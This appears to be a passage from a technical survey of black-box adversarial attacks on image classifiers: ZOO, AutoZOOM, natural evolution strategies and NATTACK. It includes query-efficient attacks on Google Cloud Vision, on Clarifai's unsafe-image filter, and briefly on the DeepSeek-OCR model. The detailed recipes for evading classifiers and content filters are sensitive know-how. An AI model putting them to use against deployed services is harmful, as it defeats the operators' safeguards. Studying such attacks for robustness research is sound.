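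Changing one value in the small perturbation shifts a smooth patch of the large one, so the slope for that value is a weighted sum of the slopes of all the pixels in the patch. The patch has a strong effect if most of these slopes have the same sign, but slopes that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel cancel out, so the small perturbation can't use them. For some images, a successful perturbation this coarse may not exist.

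Chen and colleagues therefore enlarge the search space in stages, whenever the loss stops falling noticeably. They scale the perturbation found so far from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 and later to 128 × 128, which raises the number of values from 3,072 to 12,288 and then to 49,152. A pass at the last stage takes 384 iterations, but by then the coarser stages have already lowered the loss.

Their remaining acceleration is to sample pixels near the main object more often than those in the corners, because they usually matter more. The attack divides the perturbation into 8 × 8 regions for each colour, finds the largest change so far in each region, and makes the sampling probabilities proportional to these changes. If the largest change is 0.03 in one region and 0.01 in another, ZOO picks values from the first region three times as often. It updates the probabilities as the attack proceeds. Under this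 rule, a region that hasn't changed would never be queried, which is a good reason to sample evenly at the 32 × 32 stage, as Chen and colleagues do.

### Results on small images

MNIST contains 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The attack doesn't need the accelerations on either dataset. From each dataset, Chen and colleagues drew 200 images for untargeted attacks and 100 for targeted attacks, which aimed for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Each cell below gives the success rate and, where they reported it, the mean ℓ2 distance.

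| Attack | MNIST untargeted | MNIST targeted | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 0.180 | 100%, 0.380 |
| ZOO with Adam | 100%, 1.50 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 100%, 0.200 | 96.8%, 0.399 |
| ZOO with Newton | 100%, 1.52 | 98.9%, 2.06 | 100%, 0.236 | 97.0%, 0.542 |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3%, 3.61 | 26.7%, 5.27 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 |
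| Surrogate, one sign step | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

ZOO nearly matches the white-box attack here, which is less surprising given that it measures each value many times. It visits each of the 784 values about 490 times in 3,000 iterations on MNIST, and each value about 42 times in 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10. Its mean distance in the targeted MNIST test is slightly smaller, probably because the mean leaves out the 1.1% of attacks that failed, which would tend to need large perturbations.

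The comparison with surrogates is less fair. The surrogate had the advantage of sharing the target's architecture, but Chen and colleagues started its training from only 150 images. The single sign step changed pixel values by up to 0.4, which is very visible, so its 76.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with ZOO's 100% at a distance of 0.2. However, a surrogate needs queries only during training, whereas ZOO needs thousands for every picture.

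Chen and colleagues reported the time per attack instead of the number of queries. An untargeted attack took 1.4 minutes on MNIST and 3.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the white-box attack. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) counted the queries that ZOO, with a reduced search space, used before its first success in targeted attacks. The mean on MNIST was 35,738 queries when the constant c started at 0.1 and 13,325 when it started at 10, but the larger starting value also increased the distortion at first success by about 39%. On CIFAR-10, the means ranged from 10,015 to 25,538.

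### Untargeted attacks on Inception v3

Chen and colleagues took 150 ImageNet images and skipped any that Inception v3 already misclassified. They kept the perturbation at 32 × 32, fixed c at 10 because a binary search would have taken too much computation, and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.199, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 0.373.

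A distance of 1.199, though about three times 0.373, is a change of only 0.0023 per value when spread evenly over 268,203 values. That is a little over half of one level in an 8-bit image, and Chen and colleagues could not see the difference. Saving the result as an ordinary image file, though, would round away or exaggerate much of the perturbation.

The 1,500 iterations require 384,000 queries per picture, which would cost $576 at Google's 2019 price. Chen and colleagues suggest that more iterations might have raised the success rate and reduced the distance, so the 88.9% success rate applies to ZOO with this iteration limit and this coarse space. With about 150 images, the rate also has a sampling error of roughly ±5 percentage points.

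The ZOO paper does not include a surrogate attack on ImageNet. Its stated reasons are that training a surrogate comparable to Inception v3 would take too much capacity and data, and that transfer tends to work poorly for targeted attacks. But an attacker could have used a publicly available ImageNet classifier as the surrogate without training anything. The ImageNet experiment therefore shows that ZOO can attack a large classifier, but not how much better it is than transfer on such a classifier.

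### Turning a bagel into a grand piano

The untargeted attack had failed on the bagel picture. Chen and colleagues then tried the harder task of making the classifier label it "grand piano". They allowed 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes, and enlarged the search space to 64 × 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at iteration 10,000.

The label first changed to "grand piano" at iteration 15,227. At 256 queries per iteration, that is about 3.9 million queries, or 390 times the usual budget of 10,000. That budget is enough for only 39 iterations of ZOO. The remaining 4,773 iterations used another 1.2 million queries to shrink the perturbation to a final ℓ2 length of 3.425.

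By the end, the bagel's score had fallen from 97% to about 0.6%, and the piano's had risen from 0.0006% to slightly more than the bagel's. A score of 0.6% was enough for first place because the classifier had spread the rest over the other 998 classes. With κ at zero, the loss gives no reward for widening the lead, so a small further change to the picture, such as rounding, might well undo the result. A positive κ would require a wider lead, and probably a larger perturbation to reach it.

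Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time.

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final ℓ2 distance | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.7 |
| No staged enlargement | none | none | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.2 |
| No reset of Adam | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.1 |

Staged enlargement matters most. The objective starts at about 120, which is c times the initial gap of 12, and without the stages it had only about halved after 20,000 iterations. Chen and colleagues attribute this slow progress to the large space that the run had to search from the start. The attack also failed on this picture when it searched only the small 32 × 32 space.

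With importance sampling, ZOO first succeeded 2,176 iterations earlier, using about 557,000 fewer queries, a reduction of 12.5%. This compares only one run of each version, and ZOO picks its values at random, so part of the difference could be luck.

The reset in the last row clears Adam's running averages when the attack first succeeds. The perturbation tends to grow before that point and should shrink afterwards. At the 128 × 128 stage, ZOO visits a typical value once in 384 iterations, so an average over roughly ten slopes covers almost 4,000 iterations. Without the reset, these old slopes would keep pushing the image toward "piano" after the attack had succeeded. Clearing the averages reduced the final distance by only 1.6%.

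Tu and colleagues tested ZOO more broadly, on 50 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes. It succeeded on 38 of them, after a mean of 2.23 million queries, so the bagel image took a large but not extreme number. Each failure would have run for all 20,000 iterations, or 5.12 million queries.

Later work on large inputs has mostly moved away from measuring one value at a time. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such estimates as very precise but too resource-intensive, and recommend searching a smaller space. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports that a method combining random directions with Adam-style updates converged faster and succeeded more often in ImageNet attacks than zeroth-order coordinate descent. This doesn't quite show that the method outperforms ZOO, because the coordinate method tested took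 fixed steps, while ZOO already used Adam.

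## AutoZOOM and grouped estimation, which search a smaller space of changes

ZOO's staged enlargement, which begins with a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, is one case of a more general method. The attacker writes the perturbation as D(w), where w is a list of m numbers and D is a decoder, a fixed rule that turns w into a full-size perturbation. The number m is much smaller than d, the number of pixel values. The attack estimates the gradient of L(x + D(w)) with respect to w. Each query still sends a full-size image, but the search has only m dimensions. Later attacks build D from square tiles or cosine waves.

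### What a smaller space saves and loses

Suppose the four-pixel image from earlier, with gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2), has a starting margin loss of 0.030, and ε is 0.05. The attacker can change all four pixel values independently, or group them in pairs and change both values in a pair by the same amount.

| Allowed changes | Queries for an exact gradient (one-sided) | Lowest margin within the bound |
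|---|---|---|
| All four values free | 5 | −0.015 |
| Pixel 1 tied to 2, and 3 to 4 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Pixel 1 tied to 4, and 2 to 3 | 3 | −0.005 |

Tying pixel 1 to pixel 2 makes their slopes of 0.4 and −0.2 partly cancel, and the margin can't fall below 0.005. More queries won't help, because D cannot produce an adversarial perturbation with this pairing. Tying pixel 1 to pixel 4 takes the same number of queries and succeeds, but the attacker doesn't know the slopes beforehand, so can't tell which pairing is better.

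Suppose D is linear and preserves lengths, and let s be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the set of perturbations D can produce. Then q random directions in the small space capture on average q/m of that share, so the average squared cosine with the full gradient is s · q/m, instead of q/d for the full space. The smaller space helps only if s is larger than m/d.

For a 32 × 32 colour perturbation of an Inception v3 image, m/d is 3,072/268,203, or 1.15%. A random subspace of that size would contain 1.15% of the gradient's squared length on average, so searching it would gain the attacker nothing. If the subspace contains 10% instead, 50 directions give a cosine of 0.040 between the estimated and true gradients, rather than 0.014. Reaching 0.040 in the full space would take almost nine times as many queries. But the cosine in the subspace can't exceed √0.1 ≈ 0.32, no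 matter how many queries the attacker makes.

### Random groups and principal components

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, tried two ways of measuring fewer slopes. In random grouping, the attacker shuffles the pixel values into groups of k. For each group, the attacker makes one query with all its values raised by δ and another with them lowered by δ, then divides the difference in loss by 2δk. This gives the group's average slope, which the attacker uses for every value in the group. With groups of eight, an MNIST image needs 196 queries per gradient instead of 1,568.

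Choosing groups at random amounts to choosing D at random, so random groups should do no better per query than random directions. Groups of eight capture about an eighth of the gradient's squared length, and 98 random directions would capture the same share with the same number of queries. However, the attack draws new groups for every gradient estimate, so no perturbation is ruled out for the whole attack.

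The other method uses principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures the slope along each leading component, multiplies each component by its slope and adds up the results. The method requires images similar to the target's training data and assumes that the classifier is sensitive to changes along these components.

The table gives success rates, with queries per image in brackets. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

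| Slopes measured | MNIST, one step, untargeted | MNIST, many steps, targeted | CIFAR-10, one step, untargeted | CIFAR-10, many steps, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 92.9% (1,568) | 99.7% (62,720) | 86.0% (6,144) | 100% (61,440) |
| Random groups of eight | 61.5% (196) | 73.8% (8,000) | 66.8% (768) | 97.0% (about 8,000) |
| Principal components | 88.1% (200) | 96.2% (8,000) | 66.9% (800) | 81.0% (about 8,000) |

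On MNIST, principal components do much better than random groups for the same number of queries, so they must contain more of the gradient than random groups do. On CIFAR-10, the two methods do equally well after one step, which suggests that the 400 components used there contain little more of the gradient than a random choice would. Over many steps the groups do better, probably because the attack keeps redrawing them but never measures slopes outside its fixed components. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, addresses the mismatch between the principal components of images and the gradient by taking its components from the gradients of a reference model.

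Bhagoji and colleagues calculate that ZOO uses 192 times as many queries as their grouped attack on MNIST and 67 times as many on CIFAR-10. Much of that gap probably depends on when one stops counting, because ZOO keeps shrinking the perturbation after it first succeeds. Its total on MNIST in this comparison is 1.5 million queries, while Tu and colleagues counted a mean of under 36,000 before its first success.

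### The test on Clarifai

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's hosted filter for unsafe images, using random grouping. They collected 30 images, of which the filter flagged 21. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. With groups of 10,000 values and five steps, it got 16 of the 21 images past the filter, or 76%. Bhagoji and colleagues then used smaller groups and more steps on the five failures and succeeded on four, which produced the 95.2% success rate in the main paper. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average.

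The 76% figure better indicates how the attack performs with settings fixed in advance, although it comes from only 21 images. With groups of 10,000, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The large perturbation bound probably helped the attack, since even random noise with half that bound succeeded 19.4% of the time on CIFAR-10.

Rounding the scores to two decimals was an effective defence on MNIST, where no version of the attack succeeded on more than 28% of images. The single-step attack succeeded on 11% of images when it measured each value separately, and on 19% when it measured values in groups of 100, which changes the rounded scores more easily.

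### How AutoZOOM works

AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's objective and the Adam optimizer but uses two queries per iteration instead of ZOO's 256. It draws one random direction in the small space and takes a one-sided difference along that direction.

After its first success, AutoZOOM can average over more directions, because shrinking the perturbation while keeping the wrong label requires a more accurate gradient estimate. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found little benefit in using more than four directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using one direction throughout was enough to reach a distortion similar to ZOO's.

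The AutoZOOM paper also proves an upper bound on the estimate's average squared error. For one direction, the bound is about four times the squared length of the gradient, whereas an estimate of zero would have an error equal to that squared length. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why one direction is enough. A better explanation is that each estimate points slightly toward the true gradient on average, and Adam's running average combines roughly the last ten estimates.

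AutoZOOM's decoder can be bilinear enlargement, which requires no training, or the decoder half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The attacker trains the autoencoder on unlabelled images before the attack, without querying the target classifier. Tu and colleagues hoped that a decoder trained to reconstruct images would produce perturbations containing faint shapes of the target class.

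### Query counts against ZOO

Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 images from each dataset. The table gives the mean number of queries before the first success, with the constant c starting at 10. Success rates were at least 97% on the two small-image datasets, and the table gives the ImageNet rates in brackets.

| Attack and decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 (76%) |
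| ZOO, autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 (92%) |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 612 | 624 | 14,229 (100%) |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 (100%) |

In untargeted ImageNet attacks, the mean fell from 271,628 queries with ZOO to 1,695 with bilinear AutoZOOM.

The 99.4% reduction in queries from ZOO to bilinear AutoZOOM comes from using fewer queries per iteration, not from searching a smaller space, since all four versions search spaces of the same size (3,072 values for ImageNet). On ImageNet, ZOO needed about 8,700 iterations and AutoZOOM about 7,100, but each ZOO iteration used 128 times as many queries. Both used a step size of 0.002, and Adam moves a value by roughly that much however accurately the attacker knows its slope. ZOO's extra queries made its slope estimates more accurate, but its small steps hardly used that accuracy, and larger steps might have narrowed the gap.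 AutoZOOM's first adversarial images on ImageNet also had about three times the distortion of ZOO's.

Bilinear enlargement achieves almost the entire saving in queries without a trained decoder. On ImageNet, its saving over ZOO is 99.97% of what AutoZOOM achieves with an autoencoder. The autoencoder version uses 5% fewer queries than the bilinear version on ImageNet, 17% fewer on MNIST and 58% fewer on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet test used only 50 images, so the 5% difference could easily be due to chance. Tu and colleagues recommend the bilinear version for testing classifiers because it is easier to set up.

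To isolate the effect of the smaller space, they also ran AutoZOOM on full-size perturbations. The smaller space saved 35–40% of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the full-size attack never succeeded within 200,000 queries. But the targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues works at full size on the same classifier, with a median of 11,550 queries. The two attacks limit the perturbation differently, so their query counts aren't strictly comparable, but the second attack's success shows that a small space isn't essential. AutoZOOM may need one because it relies on a single direction per step, while the attack of Ilyas and colleagues averages over many random directions before each step.

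### What the decoder has learned

The conditions of AutoZOOM's ImageNet test should have favoured any benefit from the decoder's training data. Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 9,000 images from ten classes, and took both the attacked images and the target classes from the same ten. The autoencoder still saved only 5%. They didn't compare decoders trained on different images, so their results don't show whether the training data matters.

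Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained a decoder to produce perturbations that fool four public ImageNet classifiers, whereas AutoZOOM's decoder learns to reconstruct images. Their attack, TREMBA, then searches the decoder's codes with random directions to fool a different classifier. They compared TREMBA with AutoZOOM's decoder and with the same kind of random-direction search applied directly to pixels. The targeted attacks aimed for the class "tench", a fish, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031 and up to 50,000 queries. The ranges below cover four target classifiers, and the means include a penalty for failed attacks.

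| Search space | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM's decoder | 26–32% | 37,628–40,195 |
| Pixels | 94–98% | 10,276–14,418 |
| TREMBA's decoder | 96–99% | 853–1,210 |

The attack did far worse with the reconstruction decoder than with no decoder. Part of the reason may be that Tu and colleagues designed AutoZOOM to minimize ℓ2 distance, and Huang and Zhang removed its rule for changing the number of directions. But in this test, searching a code that is good for reconstructing photographs was clearly a poor way to find small adversarial perturbations. TREMBA's advantage can't be attributed to the training images alone, because its decoder also carries information from four surrogate models.

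The best decoder also depends on the classifier being attacked. On an ImageNet classifier whose training included adversarial images, AutoZOOM succeeded in 38.8% of untargeted attacks, compared with 29.7% for the pixel search. Huang and Zhang suspect that smooth perturbations work better against such classifiers.

*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tests the effect of training data more closely, although its network predicts gradients from images and doesn't decode perturbations. On MNIST, a network trained on the gradients of only one classifier did about as badly as an untrained network with the same architecture. The paper's own training method, which aims to carry over to new classifiers, did much better. This supports choosing the training objective carefully, but provides little evidence about which photographs a reconstruction decoder should learn from.

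### Searching a diffusion model's latent space

More recent work searches the codes of much larger image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in small steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use only the target's scores, whereas other diffusion attacks take guidance from a surrogate. Their attack runs the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards on the original image's latent and then forwards again. It adjusts the latent at the start and after each forward step, using at most 60 or 120 queries each time, or 360 or 720 in total.

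They tested six existing score-based methods for making these adjustments. The best used one-sided differences along random directions. It reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries and to 12.1% with 720. Changing all the latent values together was again far more efficient than changing them one at a time, which left accuracy at 70.8% with 720 queries.

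These counts aren't comparable with those for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, because the attack doesn't limit the final change in pixel values. It can alter textures, such as the characters on a number plate, as long as the picture still looks natural. Chen, Cheng and colleagues do limit each adjustment of the latent, and the attack's success depends heavily on that limit. With 360 queries, tightening it from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the average accuracy of two of the classifiers from 22.4% to 78.9%.

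## The natural evolution strategies attack of 2018 and the attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues measure a batch of random directions per step at full image size, whereas AutoZOOM measures one in a small space. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that improve a probability distribution over candidates instead of a single candidate. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) sets out the general method. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues used a simplified version to train neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots, and Ilyas and colleagues applied that version to images.

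### From an expected loss to finite differences

For a targeted attack, let the loss L be minus the logarithm of the chosen class's score, so that lowering L raises the score.

The attacker surrounds the current image x with noisy copies z = x + σu. Here u is a random direction with normally distributed entries, as before, and σ is the size of the noise. Let π(z|x) be the probability density of the copy z when the noise is centred on x. The expected loss over all copies is

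J(x) = ∫ L(z) π(z|x) dz.

The aim is to move x so that J falls. Since x appears only in the density, the gradient of J is the integral of L(z) times the gradient of π(z|x). The next step, which *Natural Evolution Strategies* calls the log-likelihood trick, uses the fact that the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. This turns the integral back into an average over noisy copies, which the attacker can estimate by sampling:

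gradient of J(x) = average of L(z) · (gradient of log π(z|x)).

For normal noise, log π(z|x) is −‖z − x‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

gradient of J(x) = average of L(x + σu) · u/σ.

This is Nesterov's formula for the gradient of a smoothed loss, with σ in place of h. A copy with a high loss adds a large multiple of its direction u to the estimate, so subtracting the estimate moves the image away from that copy.

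Following Salimans and colleagues, the attack draws its directions in antithetic pairs. For a population of n copies, it draws n/2 directions and uses each of them with both signs. The two terms for one direction add up to [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] · u/σ, and dividing the sum over all directions by n gives

ĝ = average over the n/2 directions of u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ.

The fraction is the symmetric difference along u, so the evolution-strategies estimate and the random-direction estimate are the same. With so few directions, this estimate also points almost the same way as a least-squares fit to the measured slopes.

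Suppose the chosen class is "fox", with a score of 0.10, and σ is 0.001. The two queries for one direction return fox scores of 0.1002 and 0.0998, so the losses are 2.3006 and 2.3046. The slope is (2.3006 − 2.3046)/0.002 = −2, and the direction contributes −2u to the estimate. Subtracting −2u moves the image along u, which raises the fox score.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that the estimate has nearly the same length as the true gradient, citing a theorem that random projections roughly preserve lengths. But the theorem applies to the list of measured slopes, suitably scaled, not to the full-size estimate. With 25 directions on an Inception v3 image, the full-size estimate is about 100 times as long as the gradient. This does not affect a step that uses only the signs of the estimate's components.

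### The attack loop

The paper's settings for Inception v3 are a population of 50, σ = 0.001, a step size η of 0.01 and an ℓ∞ bound ε of 0.05. One step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw 25 random directions and query the image with each one added and subtracted, which takes 50 queries.
2. Average the 25 slopes times their directions to get ĝ.
3. Combine ĝ with the estimates from earlier steps (momentum), so that errors partly average out.
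4. Take a PGD step of 0.01 against the sign of the result, then project the image back within the bound.

The loop stops when the classifier's top label is the chosen class. A pixel value can cross its whole permitted range, from 0.05 below the original to 0.05 above, in ten steps.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of queries per step. In its text, n counts all the noisy copies, so n = 50 means 50 queries, but the loop in its pseudocode runs n times and makes two queries each time, which would be 100. The median attack took 11,550 queries, so it ran for 231 steps at 50 queries per step or about 116 at 100. The text also calculates the number of steps by dividing the query limit by the queries per gradient, which fits the first reading. Either way, the median attack measured 5,775 random directions.

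Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and a limit of a million queries per image. It succeeded on 99.2% of them. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the same work, reports a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the later version's median. A minority of difficult images evidently took far more queries than the rest. The median exceeds the usual budget of 10,000 queries, so the attack would have failed on more than half of the images under that budget.

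The first version reports that the attack succeeded on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with a mean of 4,910 queries. An Inception v3 image has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but attacking it took only about five times as many queries, although the two classifiers also differ in number of classes.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their attack needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimizes ℓ2 distance and runs for a fixed number of iterations. The mean query count that Tu and colleagues later reported for ZOO's successful targeted attacks on ImageNet is about 90 times the mean for the natural evolution strategies attack, which roughly supports the lower end of the estimate.

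Because the estimator needs fewer queries, it also made harder attacks practical. Rotating an adversarial image often stops it from fooling the classifier, so the first version of the paper includes an attack that optimizes the average loss over random rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. In ten trials with ε = 0.1, the classifier gave the chosen label to 95.7% of rotated copies on average. These attacks took a mean of 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many as the ordinary ones.

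### When only the top scores are visible

With top-k scores, the chosen class is usually missing from the list at the start, so the loop above has no slope to measure.

Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting from the other end. The attacker takes a photograph that really belongs to the chosen class, so that the class appears in the list, and gradually turns it into the original picture. Two operations alternate:

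- Reduce the allowed distance to the original image, and pull every pixel value back within it, as long as the chosen class stays in the visible list.
- Take PGD steps with the estimated gradient to raise the score of the chosen class.

Suppose the original picture shows skiers, the starting picture shows a dog, and one pixel value is 0.2 in the skier picture and 0.9 in the dog picture. The allowed distance from the original starts at 0.5, which lowers the value to 0.7. When the distance has shrunk to 0.3, the value can be at most 0.5, and at the final distance of 0.05 it must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. By then the picture looks like the skiers, and the classifier still labels it "dog" only because of the small remaining differences.

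The attacker normally reduces the distance by 0.001 at a time. If a step would push the chosen class off the list, the attacker tries a shorter step. If a very short step also fails, the attacker restores the previous distance and halves future reductions. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 450 reductions at the normal rate. The median attack used 49,624 queries. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that allows at most 992 estimates, or roughly two per reduction.

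Implementing the published pseudocode as written would lower the chosen class's probability, because the pseudocode estimates the gradient of that probability and then subtracts it. Subtracting the gradient of L is correct if L is defined as minus the logarithm of the score.

The table gives results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05. The top-ten result and the means come from the first version of the paper.

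| Scores visible | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 24,780 |
| Top ten | 95.5% | – | 104,342 |
| Top one | 93.6% | 49,624 | – |

Showing only the top score multiplied the median number of queries by 4.3, and showing only the top ten multiplied the mean by 4.2. The extra nine scores therefore seem to have saved few queries, which makes sense because the method uses only the chosen class's score. A longer list only allows that class to fall as low as tenth place during the attack.

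If the attacker can see only the top score, the chosen class must stay in first place throughout. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of that class, and it fails only if it can't bring the image close enough to the original. A suitable photograph is easy to find for dogs but may be harder to find for an obscure label.

For classifiers that return only labels, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the score with a measure of how robust the attacker's chosen label is to random noise. This attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, typically after millions of queries.

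### Skiers labelled "dog"

Ilyas and colleagues then tried the top-k attack on Google Cloud Vision. The original photograph showed skiers, and the service returned labels such as "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture that still looked like the skiers and whose top label was "dog". The bound was ε = 0.1, twice that in the Inception v3 tests and equivalent to about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

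The service's output for the final picture was:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |
| Ice | 65% |
| Fun | 60% |
| Freezing | 60% |
| Glacial Landform | 50% |

These scores add up to 634%, so they can't be probabilities of competing classes. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by LabSix, the group to which the paper's authors belonged, calls them "uninterpretable". The 91% for "dog" does not mean 91% certainty. The attack doesn't need calibrated scores, only a score that rises as the picture becomes more dog-like to the classifier. The service still recognized snow and winter, so it did not misread the whole scene.

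Two other features of the service made this attack harder than those in the Inception v3 tests. Google published no full list of its labels, so the attacker could choose only a label the service had returned for another image. The number of labels returned also varied from image to image, so the chosen label could disappear even if its score had not fallen.

The first version of the paper includes an untargeted attack on the same service, again with ε = 0.1. The service gave a picture of a rifle several labels, including "weapon" and "firearm". Replacing "firearm" with "weapon" would not have been a meaningful success, so Ilyas and colleagues minimized the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun". The original class no longer appeared in the output for the final image.

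Ilyas and colleagues demonstrate each attack once. They report neither a success rate over many pictures nor a query count for the service, and the 93.6% from the Inception v3 tests can't substitute for either. The skier picture shows that a targeted attack was possible on a real service with partial scores. An earlier approach built adversarial images on several surrogate models and sent them to Clarifai without any preliminary queries, but only 18% of its targeted images worked there.

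As with ZOO's tiny step, rounding in ordinary image files would erase most of each random direction. Noise with σ = 0.001 changes the stored level of only about 5% of the values in an unmodified picture, so an attack on a service that accepts such files would probably need a larger σ.

Researchers have since attacked the same service with far fewer queries, though with easier goals. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only the service's labels and ran untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05, counting any change in the top label as a success. One version succeeded on 91% of images with a mean of 23 queries, and another on 100% with a mean of 19. On a service with overlapping labels, a different top label may be a much smaller change than getting skiers labeled as a dog.

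*GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a score-based attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition that used at most 400 queries. The attack changed no more than 50 pixels, with no limit on how much each could change. In the published examples, the correct class's score fell, sometimes to zero. The paper reports no success rate for its tests on these services, so they too are demonstrations.

### NATTACK

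The 2018 attack uses the distribution over noisy copies only to estimate a gradient for one image. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a distribution that lies entirely within the perturbation bound and from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial.

The distribution has an adjustable centre μ. In each iteration, the attacker draws 300 samples μ + σu and turns each into a valid image before querying it. A smooth function first squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, and the attacker then cuts the perturbation back to the bound. On ImageNet, the samples have only 32 × 32 pixels, and bilinear interpolation enlarges them. The 300 queries give 300 losses, from which the attacker subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Writing L̂ for the rescaled losses, the update is

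new μ = μ − η · (average of L̂ · u) / σ.

Li and colleagues use the same estimator as Ilyas and colleagues, but with a different loss. Ilyas and colleagues query the noisy copies, take a step and then project the image back to the bound. Li and colleagues project every sample before querying it, so they measure the loss of an image the attacker could actually submit.

The noise is also much wider. With σ = 0.1 before the squeezing, a mid-grey pixel value typically moves by about 0.05, which exceeds the usual bound of 0.031. The samples therefore cover much of the permitted region, whereas noise of 0.001 yields only samples very close to the current image. Wider noise should help against classifiers whose loss is jagged at small scales, as it was with many defences of the time.

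Li and colleagues tested their attack on 13 defences from 2018 and 2019. It succeeded on every image against six of them and on more than 90% of images against another five. The table compares it with the 2018 attack on four defended classifiers and an undefended one. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.031, except for pixel deflection, where it was 0.015.

| Defence | Dataset | Ilyas and colleagues | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
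| None (Inception v3) | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial training, with pixel values encoded as strings of bits | CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Pixel deflection (moving random pixels, then removing noise) | ImageNet | 8.5% | 100% |

NATTACK's advantage appears on defended classifiers. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images, held up best. Against it, a white-box attack succeeded on 46.9% of images, about as many as NATTACK. The remaining images were apparently hard to attack even with the gradient, so better estimates of it would not have helped much.

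Li and colleagues reached these success rates by allowing a generous limit of up to 180,000 queries per image (600 iterations of 300 queries) in the standard run, and then adjusting the settings for images on which it had failed. They also trained a network to predict a good starting centre for each image, which cut the average ImageNet attack from 71 seconds to 48.

Li and colleagues also tested their changes to the 2018 attack on the classifier that encodes pixel values as bits, adding them one at a time. Moving the projection inside the loss raised the success rate from 42.3% to 54.7%. Adding the squeezing function raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the losses raised it to 90.9%. The paper's theoretical argument relies mostly on the projection, but the squeezing function contributed more than twice as much. This classifier takes CIFAR-10 images, which the attack searches at full size, so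 the gain from squeezing can't have come from a smaller search space.

### A current use on a text-reading model

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues still described the random-direction estimator as widely used in score-based attacks. Sun and colleagues have extended the estimator to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads a page and returns only text, without scores. Their loss therefore measures how much of the original transcription remains in the new output. It is 1 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

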